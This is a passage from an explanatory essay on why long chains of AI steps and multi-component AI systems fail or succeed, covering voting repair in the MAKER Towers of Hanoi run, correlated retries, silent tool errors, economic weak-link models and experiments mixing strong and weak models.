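The best evidence that repair can make very long chains work comes from the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that made every move correctly. Leading reasoning models working alone could rarely solve the puzzle with more than five or six disks.

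MAKER gives each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small and inexpensive language model. The prompt contains the general strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. The next call starts from that position, so its prompt doesn't need a long history.

The system repairs errors by voting on every move. It asks for more answers until one answer leads every other by k votes. If each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case, the vote picks the right move with probability

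1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Raising this to the power of the number of moves gives the chance of a perfect solution.

| Lead needed to win | 1 answer in 1,000 is wrong | 1 answer in 100 is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 vote (no repair) | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 2 votes | 35% | almost 0 |
| 3 votes | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 votes | almost 100% | 99% |

Each extra vote by which the winning answer must lead divides the error rate by a large factor, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. Meyerson and colleagues first measured the error rate on a sample of moves. It was about 1 in 1,000 for answers of normal length, and they chose a lead of three.

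They therefore needed at least three answers per move, or more than 3.1 million in all. Almost all the cost came from those first three rounds, although one move took 18. They estimated costs before the full run, and the small model was thousands of dollars cheaper than the other commercial models they considered. A model that made no errors would still have cost more because its price per answer was higher.

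Splitting the work so finely also makes the voting affordable. If one call had to make 1,000 moves in a row, two calls would agree on the whole sequence only if both got every move right. With an error rate of 1 in 100 moves, Meyerson and colleagues' formula implies that this would cost more than 10,000 times as much as making one move per call.

The voting formula assumes that errors are independent, so errors with a common cause could make the vote pick a wrong answer. In a test on 10,000 random moves, two separate runs never got the same move wrong. In the full run, however, when the system accepted long or badly formatted answers, shared errors were more common than they would be if errors were independent. Answers longer than about 700 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, were wrong about 10 per cent of the time. MAKER removed many of the shared errors by discarding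 answers that were above 750 tokens or in the wrong format and asking again.

Errors in most other work are harder to correct this way. The researchers supplied both the strategy and the division into steps, so the system never had to work out what to do next. Every step was the same sort of small decision, and the error rate hardly changed as the number of disks grew. A program could compare two answers exactly because a move consists of a disk and two pegs, whereas two good answers about a sick plant may use different words. The researchers also knew every correct move in advance, so they could measure the error rate and choose the lead before paying for the full run.

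The right answer must be the most common one at every step, so good average accuracy isn't enough, as with Condorcet's majority votes. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle and that they tested how well models carry out a plan, not whether they can devise one.

### Retries that repeat the mistake

The repaired-step formula gives every retry the same chance as the first try. But an agent that fails often keeps the failed attempt in its context, the text that the model reads before it answers, and may copy the mistake. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models this with a task of T steps and two error rates per step, ε₀ on the first attempt and a higher ε₁ on every later one. A first attempt succeeds with probability p₀ = (1 − ε₀)^T and a later one with probability p₁ = (1 − ε₁)^T. The chance of at least one success in K attempts is

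1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K − 1)

Yang applied the formula to results that the company Verdent published for its coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The agent solved 76.1 per cent of the problems in one attempt and 81.2 per cent within three. If the attempts had been independent, three would have solved 98.6 per cent. The chance that a retry succeeds, p₁, has to be 0.113 to match the 81.2 per cent, which is about a seventh of the first attempt's success rate. If a task has eight steps, as Yang assumes, an error rate of 3.4 per cent per step grows to 23.9 per cent over the whole task.

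The formula was bound to match Verdent's results almost exactly because Yang chose its two unknowns to match two numbers. The same scores could occur without any spoiled retries if some problems were too hard for the agent. For example, if it solved 81 per cent of the problems on 94 per cent of attempts and never solved the rest, three fresh attempts would also reach about 81 per cent.

Yang's other data suggest that task difficulty matters a great deal. Two agents that started each attempt afresh also gained far less than independent attempts would. One agent's success rate rose from 33.2 per cent in one attempt to 49.5 per cent in five, while independent attempts would have reached 86.7 per cent. The other's rose from 26.8 to 44.1 per cent, while independent attempts would have reached 79.0 per cent. Yang attributes these gaps to differences between tasks but treats the Verdent gap as contamination.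 The Verdent data can't separate the two causes. Retrying the same failed problems with and without the record of the first attempt could separate them.

Repeated runs of METR's tasks also tend to have the same outcome. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's sets of repeated runs in which the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83 per cent of sets, compared with about 60 per cent expected if runs were independent. In arithmetic tests by Liu and colleagues, models with similar accuracy on the first try solved very different shares of the problems after many tries. A developer therefore can't predict how much retries will help from a component's average quality.

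Yang recommends clearing the context before each retry, which always helps in Yang's model because old attempts can only do harm. In practice, the record of a failure can be useful. LEAP's record included error messages from Lean, a reliable checker, that located the fault. An agent's own account of a failed attempt, however, may contain the reasoning that caused the failure.

A retry also requires the system to detect its own failure. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a study of ten leading agents in which neither longer reasoning nor more attempts reliably improved the results. One cause was a "verification gap", meaning the agent could not identify which of its attempts had solved the task.

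### Errors without an error message

Tools differ in how clearly they fail. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models on 327 tasks in a simulated retail business with 1,665 tools. The agent can't see the full list of tools, so it has to search for the ones it needs. Each task takes at least five tool calls and, on average, about 25 turns.

In some versions of the test, the researchers replaced tools that the agent would need with faulty ones. They always left at least one working route to the answer. A tool for looking up the status of a refund might be replaced in three ways:

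- The substitute returns an error message, such as a notice that the service is unavailable.
- The substitute returns a useless value, such as "tuna" as the status of the refund.
- The substitute does a related but different job, such as looking up the status of the order.

GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, completed 51.9 per cent of the tasks when the researchers replaced nothing. Its score fell to about 30 per cent when only one route remained, and to 11.4 per cent when that route was the longest one. The last figure reflects both how hard it is to notice a fault and how hard it is to find a long way round it, so it doesn't measure silent errors alone. However, Liu and colleagues report that agents were especially vulnerable when a fault came without an error message.

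In the formula, an error message brings d close to 1 for that fault, while a useless value leaves detection to the agent. A person would notice "tuna" at once. A wrong but plausible status, such as "refunded" for a customer who is still waiting, would be much harder to catch, because even a careful reader would need a second source to find the error.

Silent errors are also common in systems that people already use. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, studied 150 reports of failures in systems with at least two interacting AI components, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from companies. In 51 per cent of the cases, the system kept producing wrong outputs while passing all its routine checks. Operators took 4.2 days on average to discover these failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

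Many of the faults lay between components. In one company, a scheduled job rebuilt a document search index with a new embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that the system can compare. The part that converted users' queries still used the old model. The average similarity between queries and retrieved documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41, but the search still returned documents, and the language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant ones. Nobody noticed for nine days, until a user complained. Each component passed its own checks, so a developer who measured them separately would have found no binding component.

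The study can't show how often such faults occur compared with faults inside a single component, because Paul and Nandy counted only systems with several AI components. It probably understates silent errors, since people can't report failures they haven't found.

Paul and Nandy also built a test system with six components and introduced 23 kinds of fault. Checks on the quality of what one component passes to the next caught 73 per cent of silent failures before they reached the user. If a checker caught the same share of errors at every step of a 100-step chain with s = 0.95, the chain would succeed about a quarter of the time, compared with 0.6 per cent without checks, but still far less often than most users would accept. A "circuit breaker", which stops calling a component that fails repeatedly and returns a prepared response instead, reduced the average number of components that a failure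 reached from 3.8 to 0.4. These figures come from one test system with older models, and Paul and Nandy warn against treating them as guarantees.

Careless retries can themselves cause failures. In one of the incidents, a tool returned a badly formed response and the system repeated the call without limit, which cost $2,400 over a weekend. A retry rule needs a cap on the number of tries, as in Liu, Wang and colleagues' model, and a fallback for when the system reaches it.

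### Answers that fit separately but not together

Checking every component separately can still miss an error that exists only in their combination. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example in which an orchestrator asks four specialist agents which sector will produce the largest stock-market launch by an American AI start-up in 2026. Each specialist estimates the probability for a different option: infrastructure, AI models, applications or anything else. Exactly one option must be correct, so the probabilities should add up to 1, but they added up to 2.50. At those prices, a gambler could sell a one-dollar bet on each option, collect $2.50 and pay out only $1, whatever happened.

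Kotawala considers systems in which each question belongs to one component and the orchestrator only collects the answers. He or she proves that if each component's own answers are consistent, the combined answers are guaranteed to be consistent exactly when no logical rule links questions belonging to different components. If such a rule exists, each component's answers can be consistent on their own and still break the rule when combined.

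Individual consistency is a weak standard in the example, because any single number between 0 and 1 meets it. The true probabilities add up to 1, so at least one specialist must have overestimated badly. The components were therefore not all good, but nobody could have discovered this by looking at one answer.

Kotawala tested four language models on 1,876 groups of logically related forecasting questions. The combined answers were inconsistent for between 33 and 94 per cent of the groups, depending on the kind of logical link. On 1,770 bets that had since been settled, the inconsistency caused a measurable loss for a bettor who used the forecasts as given, but almost none for one who made them consistent first.

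Giving the models more information, telling them how the questions were related, and asking another language model to merge the answers all failed to remove the inconsistency or made it worse. A simple calculation removed it by moving the answers to the nearest set of numbers that obeys all the rules. For the four sectors, this means subtracting 0.375 from each estimate, as long as none falls below zero. The calculation needs a list of the rules that link the components, so the developer has to know in advance which answers should agree.

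## Whether work can be moved away from the weak part

A developer whose disease model is right only half the time can improve the model or stop relying on it. If the orchestrator can recognise 70 per cent of plant diseases from the photograph on its own, letting it make the diagnosis raises the houseplant assistant's success rate from 45 to 63 per cent under the product rule, although no component has improved. Weakest-link calculations leave out such changes. Economists are having the same argument about whether the tasks that AI does badly will limit the growth of whole economies for good, or only until firms rearrange the work.

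### What unlimited improvement is worth

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model output as a CES function of many tasks that substitute poorly for one another, with an elasticity of substitution (sigma) of 0.3. Within each task, people and machines are perfect substitutes, so firms use whichever is cheaper.

Suppose that a group of tasks earns a share s of total income and that machines become unlimitedly productive at them. Each task enters the CES sum as its quantity raised to the power r. When r is below 0, that power shrinks towards zero as the quantity grows, so the group's term vanishes from the sum. In a competitive economy the group's share of income equals its share of the sum, which means that a fraction 1 − s of the sum remains. Output is the sum raised to the power 1/r, so it grows by the factor

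(1 − s)^(1/r)

With r = −1 and s = 0.85, output rises only by a factor of 1/0.15, or about 6.7, even though 85 per cent of the economy has become infinitely productive.

If the improved tasks become k times as productive instead, the factor at r = −1 is 1/((1 − s) + s/k). This is Amdahl's law, which gives the speed-up of a program when only part of it runs faster. If extra processors can shorten only 85 minutes of a 100-minute program, it will always take at least 15 minutes. The law applies here because r = −1 describes work in which the times of successive steps add up. It therefore also covers the speed of an agent that takes one step after another, whatever rule governs its accuracy.

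The table gives the growth in output when the improvement is unlimited.

| Share of income earned by the improved tasks | Sigma 0.3 | Sigma 0.5 (r = −1) | Sigma 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One third | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 85% | 2.3 times | 6.7 times | 296 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American output, so by this reckoning unlimited software would make the country at most a few per cent richer. The second row is Jones and Tonetti's example of AI doing all the work that people can do at a computer, which they assume accounts for half of labour income. They put the gain at 18 per cent for a sigma of 0.3, but their formula gives 19 per cent.

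The result depends heavily on sigma, and at a sigma of 1 the limit disappears. Jones and Tonetti give two reasons to think sigma is low. First, studies of how easily capital replaces labour nearly always find a sigma below 1, and one review of them puts the average at 0.3. Those studies include the effect of firms switching tasks from people to machines, so the sigma between the tasks themselves should be lower still. Second, computers' share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0, while the number of transistors on a chip has grown about 50 million times since the 1970s. If sigma were above 1, that share should have grown as computing power became abundant. This evidence is about economies, and the sigma between a planner and a search tool may be very different.

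### Growth by moving work

The history in Jones and Tonetti's paper supports both sides of the argument. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. They also calculate that if American firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, the private business sector would have lost 87 per cent of its productivity growth (the growth in output that extra workers and equipment do not explain) up to 2023. Most of that growth therefore came from moving work away from people, who improved more slowly.

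A firm that moves a task from a worker to a machine gains almost nothing at first, because it switches as soon as the machine costs no more than the worker. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving. Similarly, a developer who replaces hand-written diagnostic rules with an equally accurate language model initially sees no benefit, but the diagnosis then improves with each new model.

For these estimates, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one at different dates. If firms automated tasks at half the rate the tool reported, the minimum gap between the improvement rates of machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

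Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures in which automation produces new ideas that speed up further automation. If machines keep improving as they have across private business, income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would be under steady growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060. Income becomes infinite only if machines can eventually do every essential task. If people must always do some of them, growth ends up near the rate at which people get better at their work, which they assume is 0.5 per cent a year. In the slower case, whether machines can eventually do every essential task makes no visible difference for about 75 years.

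### What the critics change

Dominic Coey replied to an earlier version of the paper in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026). In the paper's model, a single stock of ideas makes machines better at every task. Coey expects companies to aim their research at the bottlenecks instead, because that is more profitable. This could make a large difference. If two halves of an economy earn equal incomes and combine with r = −1, doubling the productivity of both halves doubles output, which is as much as unlimited improvement of one half would achieve.

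Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model, a form of labour that companies, unlike the human population, can expand by investing. This would relieve the bottleneck only if the digital workers were good at the tasks that people still do. Coey adds that people and machines may do the bottleneck tasks together, so better machines would make people more productive at those tasks too. Coey acknowledges that such changes are much easier to suggest than to model, and offers no rival forecast.

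Another criticism is that the model does not separately represent AI research that speeds up AI research. That loop could have its own weak link, since researchers need computing power to run experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated whether computing power and research labour are substitutes, and found that the answer depended on how they specified their model. If the two are substitutes, a large supply of AI researchers could make up for scarce computing power. If sigma is below 1, computing power soon becomes the binding component, and the limit (1 − s)^(1/r) applies to research as well.

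Other optimists accept the weak-links formula but dispute the dates. They argue that if general-purpose robots could do most physical work by about 2030, the remaining human tasks would move to machines within a few years, and it would soon stop mattering how poorly those tasks substitute for others. Jones and Tonetti expect some tasks to need people for several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring a renovated building. Their slower case extrapolates the historical rate, at which about 2 per cent of the remaining human tasks moved to machines each year. The optimists assume that a system able to learn many kinds of work will break that trend. Jones and Tonetti's faster case is already closer to the optimists' view, so the disagreement is more about how fast the last tasks will move than about the value of sigma.

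Jones (2026) adds in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while making its dangers arrive sooner. Faster growth requires machines to take over the vast majority of the weak links, but someone who wants to do harm, for example by hacking the financial system, needs to damage only one.

### Freed time

Moving a task away from a person can also improve the tasks they keep. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply Kremer's product rule to a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends longer on each of the others and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

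Suppose a worker has six hours for three tasks and reaches a quality of h/(h + 1) on a task after h hours. The table shows the product of the three qualities for different numbers of automated tasks.

| Tasks given to a machine | Worker's hours on each remaining task | Worker's quality on each | Product, perfect machine | Product, machine of quality 0.60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.296 | 0.296 |
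| 1 | 3 | 0.750 | 0.563 | 0.338 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.309 |
| 3 | none left | | 1.000 | 0.216 |

The machine in the last column is worse than the worker at every task, yet giving it one task raises the product because the worker's extra hours more than make up for the machine's mistakes. Giving it a second task then lowers the product.

Firms may automate tasks in bundles, as the example of the perfect machine shows. One machine adds 0.266 of the finished product's value, so it isn't worth buying alone if it costs 0.27. Two machines add 0.561 and cost 0.54, so a firm should buy two or none. Gans and Goldfarb find that such jumps can occur even when machines improve smoothly. They also find that partial automation can raise labour income, since the worker's remaining tasks become more valuable. Indices that add up a job's exposure to AI task by task, they find, overstate the displacement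 of workers.

Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, discusses a remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that when AI automates 90 per cent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 per cent. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents can improve the service by spending longer on strategy, or may finish sooner instead. If the remaining work takes a tenth of the time the whole job took and nobody does it more carefully, demand would have to grow tenfold to keep every lawyer busy. Firms can also change which tasks make up a job. When AI reads images, a hospital may have radiologists both consult and supervise the AI system, or give the two tasks to different specialists.

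### One check for many steps

A person who supervises AI can save time by letting it do several steps before looking at the result. Demirer and colleagues build their model of work around such chains. The AI system performs a run of adjacent steps, each feeding the next, and a person checks only the last output. If the output is wrong, the person asks the system to start the run again. With t minutes for each request and check, and a success rate q for each step, a chain costs on average

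t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

minutes of human time. The product rule is still there, but each failure now costs an extra attempt.

Suppose a data scientist takes 10 minutes to check a report that AI writes correctly 80 per cent of the time, so a correct report takes 12.5 minutes on average. Collecting the data by hand takes another 3 minutes. Asking AI to collect them and checking the result takes 4 minutes and works 90 per cent of the time, or 4.4 minutes on average, so collecting by hand is faster when this step is considered alone. But if AI collects the data and writes the report in a single chain, with one check at the end, the average total is 10/(0.9 × 0.8) = 13.9 minutes, so data collection adds only 1.4 minutes. Avoiding a separate check can therefore justify giving AI a step that a person does faster.

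Chains also make the value of better AI rise sharply. If every step has the same success rate and every check takes 3 minutes, raising that rate from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the best chain about ten times as long and cuts the human time per step from about 52 seconds to 5. If people checked every step instead, the same improvement would cut the time per step only from 200 seconds to about 182. Demirer and colleagues point out that a small improvement in AI may have almost no effect until it makes a longer chain or a different division of jobs worthwhile.

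The calculation assumes that the final check catches every error, that steps fail independently, and that checking a report takes no longer when AI has also gathered the data. The last assumption is doubtful because a person who collected the data knows where they came from, while a reader of the finished report may have to reconstruct how AI got them. A faulty step in the middle of a chain can also leave no trace in the final output, as in the search system whose wrong documents went unnoticed for nine days.

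Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions by combining an American database of the tasks in each occupation, ratings of which tasks AI could speed up, and data from Anthropic's Economic Index on how people use AI. They used a GPT model to put each occupation's tasks in order.

- Steps that AI performs tend to come next to one another in the sequence.
- Occupations whose AI-suitable steps lie scattered through the work use AI for fewer steps than occupations with the same share of suitable steps in a block.
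- When similar steps appear in different occupations, AI is more likely to perform a step where it also performs the neighbouring ones.

The third finding is the most useful because it compares similar steps, which partly rules out the explanation that neighbouring steps just resemble each other. All three findings depend on a language model's estimate of the order of the work. The second fits the example of teaching, where a lecturer can delegate research, slides and examples together, whereas a tutor alternates between those tasks and a student's questions.

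Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Amdahl's law can reproduce both figures if coding makes up about 36 per cent of the work behind a release. In that case, even instantaneous coding would raise releases by only about 56 per cent, because the rest of the work, such as deciding what to build and reviewing the code, would still take time. The estimate is rough, since 180 per cent is the top of a range and more coding activity may not mean more useful code. It also does not show that the limit will last, since companies that still review AI's code the way they reviewed people's may be close to the point where a different arrangement becomes worthwhile.

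### Handing work to another agent

An orchestrator with a weak tool can call another tool, do the task itself, or divide the task among several agents, but each handoff adds a chance of failure. In the houseplant assistant, using a second specialist that is right 80 per cent of the time is better than relying on the orchestrator's own 70 per cent only if the photograph and the diagnosis pass between them intact more than 87.5 per cent of the time. The orchestrator also has to detect that the tool is failing, which is harder when the tool gives no error message, as in the simulated retail business.

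An agent that does all the work itself can also lose accuracy, because language models often become less accurate as their text context fills up. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) compares this loss with the loss from handoffs. It measures losses on a logarithmic scale, so that the losses of successive steps add up; a loss of 0.02 cuts the chance of success by about 2 per cent. In the simplest version of the model, each step adds k tokens to the context, and the loss at each step grows by λ for every token in the context. Each handoff adds a loss of h, but the agent that takes over starts with a summary of s tokens instead of the full history.

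A single agent's extra loss grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, because each step is worse than the last. The handoff losses grow only in proportion to it. If a fresh agent does every step, splitting wins once the number of steps exceeds

2(h + λs) / (λk)

Anchan and Sen's example is an agent that reconciles a financial ledger, with λ = 0.000005, k = 400, s = 300 and h = 0.02. A single agent does better for up to 21 transactions, and a series of agents does better for 22 or more. They also calculate that in a long task each agent should do about √(2h/(λk)) steps. Here that is between four and five transactions, so changing agents after every transaction would be wasteful.

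If λ is zero, the single agent always does at least as well as multiple agents. Anchan and Sen use this to explain why researchers have reached opposite conclusions about multi-agent systems. Proofs that a single agent can't do worse assume that it uses a long context perfectly, while some of the results favouring multiple agents come from tasks too long for one context.

Anchan and Sen tested the model on ledgers with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. Some transactions referred to earlier ones only by number, so the agent needed its history or a good summary. The single agent got 2.7 per cent of steps wrong when its context held fewer than 2,000 tokens and 71 per cent wrong when it held more than 36,000. The split system changed agents every five transactions and passed on a short note. Anchan and Sen predicted the success rates of both systems from the single agent's error rates and a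 separate measurement of handoffs. A run counted as successful if every step other than percentage fees was right and every note carried the balance forward correctly.

| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Split, predicted | Split, observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The split system also ended with the right balance more often, on 64 per cent of the shortest ledgers compared with 49 per cent for the single agent, and on 10 per cent of the longest compared with 0 per cent. At 100 transactions, the split system read about a tenth as much text, because the single agent rereads its whole history at every step.

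The predictions were good, but they covered one model and one task, and Anchan and Sen settled the details of the analysis after all the runs had finished. The predicted crossover was at 10 transactions, with a plausible range of 6 to 27, but Anchan and Sen tested nothing shorter than 20. The measured handoff loss was 0.036, with a range that included zero. Longer notes seemed to lose less. MAKER went further and passed on the complete position of the disks, since a task of a million steps needs handoffs that almost never lose anything.

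Whether a component is weak also depends on how the system uses its output. In an earlier test, Anchan and Sen gave the same model arithmetic problems after up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. Its arithmetic stayed about as accurate as before, but it left out the required answer line in 25.5 per cent of cases at the longest length and in none at the shortest. In 47 of those 51 cases the number was right, but a program that reads only the answer line would reject all 47. Anchan and Sen expect that repeating the instruction beside the question would help, which would be much cheaper than adding an agent.

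Some weaknesses remain wherever the work is moved. Anchan and Sen cite an audit in which an expert divided the analysis of long price tables among specialised agents. GPT-5's score rose from 57.0 to 96.5, but the score of GPT-4o, an older model, rose only from 22.1 to 22.6. Splitting the task removes errors caused by a crowded context, but if a model makes the same errors in a short context, the developer needs a better model or a checker that can catch them. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, makes the corresponding point about people, that AI that only reduces the context lost between workers can change who does what without automating any task.

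## What experiments find when strong and weak parts are mixed

The four-way test for amplification can also show which rule a system follows, because each rule predicts different scores. Suppose two components each have a weak version (quality 0.4) and a strong version (quality 0.9).

| Rule | Both weak | Only the first strong | Only the second strong | Both strong | Joint gain minus separate gains |
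| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.81 | +0.25 |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 | +0.50 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Maximum | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.50 |
| Parallel | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.99 | −0.25 |

The last column is positive for amplification and negative for substitution. Testing only uniform systems can't distinguish the minimum, average and maximum rules, because all three predict 0.40 for two weak components and 0.90 for two strong ones. Mixed pairings do distinguish them. The product and minimum rules give nearly the same prediction for mixed pairings, so telling those two apart requires testing two weak components together.

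Whether two components interact depends on the scale used to measure success. Under the product rule, each upgrade multiplies the success rate by 2.25, so the components don't interact on a logarithmic scale, where multiplying becomes adding. The average rule shows no interaction in percentage points but looks like substitution in logarithms, since one upgrade multiplies the success rate by 1.63 and the other then multiplies it by only 1.38. Under the parallel rule, each upgrade divides the failure rate by six, so the interaction disappears on a logarithmic scale of failure rates. The minimum rule shows complementarity and the maximum rule shows substitution on all these scales, because one of the two upgrades changes nothing under either rule.

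The experiment also needs enough tasks to distinguish the interaction from chance. If the product rule holds and each pairing attempts its own 100 tasks, the estimated interaction of 0.25 has a standard error of about 0.09, which is small enough. With 20 tasks per pairing, the standard error rises to about 0.19, which is too large.

### One model finds the task and another solves it

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025) came close to running this experiment in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*. Their program, LLMSelector, chooses a language model for each component of a system. One test system received a table of 200 numbered tasks. One component had to find the task with a given number, and the other had to solve it. Every task had the form "What is X + (10.9 > 10.11)?", where a true comparison counts as 1.

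Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, always found the right task but treated 10.9 as smaller than 10.11. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, also from 2024, solved every task correctly but often picked the wrong one from the table.

| Finds the task | Solves the task | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 30% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% |

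Claude was the strong finder and the weak solver, and Gemini was the reverse. For the all-Claude system, the maximum rule predicts 100 per cent and the average rule predicts 50, so the observed zero rules out both. This is a series system. The results can't distinguish the product rule from the minimum rule, because every pairing has at least one component that always succeeds or always fails, and the two rules then predict the same result.

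The same puzzle shows why upgrading one component at a time can fail in a series system. With OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as both finder and solver, the system got nothing right, and replacing only one of them with any of the other four candidate models didn't help. A search that kept only changes that raised the final score therefore stopped there. LLMSelector used another language model to judge each component's output separately, so it could identify Claude as a better finder even while the solver still got every answer wrong. It reached the perfect pairing after trying 10 of the 25 possible ones.

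Chen and colleagues designed that puzzle to study the system. On four established benchmarks, mixing models gave a much smaller gain over using the best single model in every role.

| Task | Best single model in every role | Mix chosen by LLMSelector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting a program's output | 89% | 95% |
| Writing a paragraph that uses 20 to 30 given concepts | 75% | 84% |
| Short factual questions | 21% | 28% |
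| Checking factual claims | 65% | 70% |

These scores compare uniform systems with the final mix, so they show that models have different strengths but not whether the components amplify one another. One example from the factual questions looks like substitution. Three models proposed answers and three others debated them. When three different models proposed 8, 3 and −18, the debaters correctly chose 3. When GPT-4o filled every role, all three proposals were 8, so the debaters had no correct answer to choose.

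Like every rule in the table of predictions, LLMSelector's search relies on the assumption that a better component never makes the whole system worse. Chen and colleagues also assume that the best model for one component stays the best whatever models fill the other roles, and that choosing it doesn't harm the other components. They acknowledge that these last two assumptions don't always hold in practice.

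### Sixteen combinations of four components

*Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends the test to four components with a benchmark called CapaBench. Its agents have separate components for planning, reasoning about the next step, choosing the exact action and reflecting on failures. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, fills all four roles at first. The researchers then substitute a stronger model in every possible combination of roles, which gives 16 versions of the agent.

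They singled out five of the versions that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 250 algebra problems.

| Components that use Claude | Problems solved |
| --- | --- |
| None | 21.6% |
| Planning | 18.4% |
| Planning and reflection | 21.2% |
| Planning and action | 63.2% |
| Planning, reasoning and action | 78.0% |

Strengthening only the planner changed the score from 21.6 to 18.4 per cent. Yang and colleagues call this an improvement, but it is a small fall that chance could explain. Once the planner was strong, a better action component added 45 points and better reflection added 3. The maximum rule fits these results badly, because under it one strong component should have been enough. The minimum and product rules fit better, but so does a weighted average that gives planning almost no weight. Distinguishing the weighted average from the other two requires the score for a strong action component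 with a weak planner.

To summarise all 16 scores, the researchers use the Shapley value, a measure from game theory. It is the gain from upgrading a component, averaged over every order of upgrading the four. The values add up to the difference in score between the all-weak and all-strong systems. The table gives the values for Claude in percentage points, using rewards instead of success rates for the robot tasks.

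| Task | All Llama | All Claude | Planning | Reasoning | Action | Reflection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theorem proving | 5.5 | 85.3 | 1.2 | 5.7 | 66.0 | 6.9 |
| Mathematics | 18.0 | 83.4 | 3.8 | 13.1 | 44.2 | 4.2 |
| Operating a computer | 1.0 | 60.8 | 7.8 | 45.8 | 7.1 | −0.8 |
| Robot cooperation | 8.9 | 92.6 | 11.4 | 38.8 | 31.9 | 1.7 |
| Ordering tickets | 19.9 | 62.9 | 0.3 | 18.6 | 21.7 | 2.4 |
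| Planning a route | 58.7 | 71.9 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 10.6 | −0.6 |
| Online shopping | 26.3 | 32.4 | −0.4 | 1.9 | 5.6 | −0.9 |

The most valuable component to upgrade depends on the task, so a developer can't assume that a ranking of components for one kind of work holds for another. Theorem proving benefits most from upgrading the action component, which has to write in a strict formal language, while operating a computer benefits most from upgrading reasoning.

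Shapley values are a poor guide to which rule applies because they divide any joint gain evenly between the components that produce it. In the experiment with qualities of 0.4 and 0.9, each component's Shapley value is 0.25 under the minimum, average and maximum rules. A developer who knows only these values can't tell whether upgrading one component alone will give none, half or all of the gain from upgrading both.

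Larger models can make a system worse. When Yang and colleagues replaced the 8-billion-parameter Llama model in every role with a 70-billion-parameter one, success at ordering tickets fell from 19.9 to 1.6 per cent. Most of the loss came from the action component. This doesn't contradict the weakest-link and complementary rules, which concern how well each component does its own job.

The researchers also built an agent from the model with the highest Shapley value in each role. If the rankings carried over to new partners, this mix should at least match the best system that used one model in every role. It beat that system on four of the seven kinds of task, by 1.5 to 5.8 points, and equalled it on two. In mathematics, however, the mix solved 83.8 per cent of the problems, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B solved 86.6 per cent when it filled every role. With 500 problems that gap could be chance,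 but there is reason to expect such losses, because the researchers measured each model alongside weak Llama partners and its value may change alongside strong ones.

They tested part of this concern on the robot tasks by using GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of Llama as the default. For the reasoning component, 92 per cent of pairs of test models kept their order. For reflection, 58 per cent did, not much better than the 50 per cent expected from random rankings.

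### Strong and weak agents in one team

Upgrading a component inside one agent may have different effects from upgrading a member of a team. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 configurations of teams and single agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. They gave both the same tools and prompts and tried to match their computing budgets. This is not the Kim group that measured shared errors on public leaderboards.

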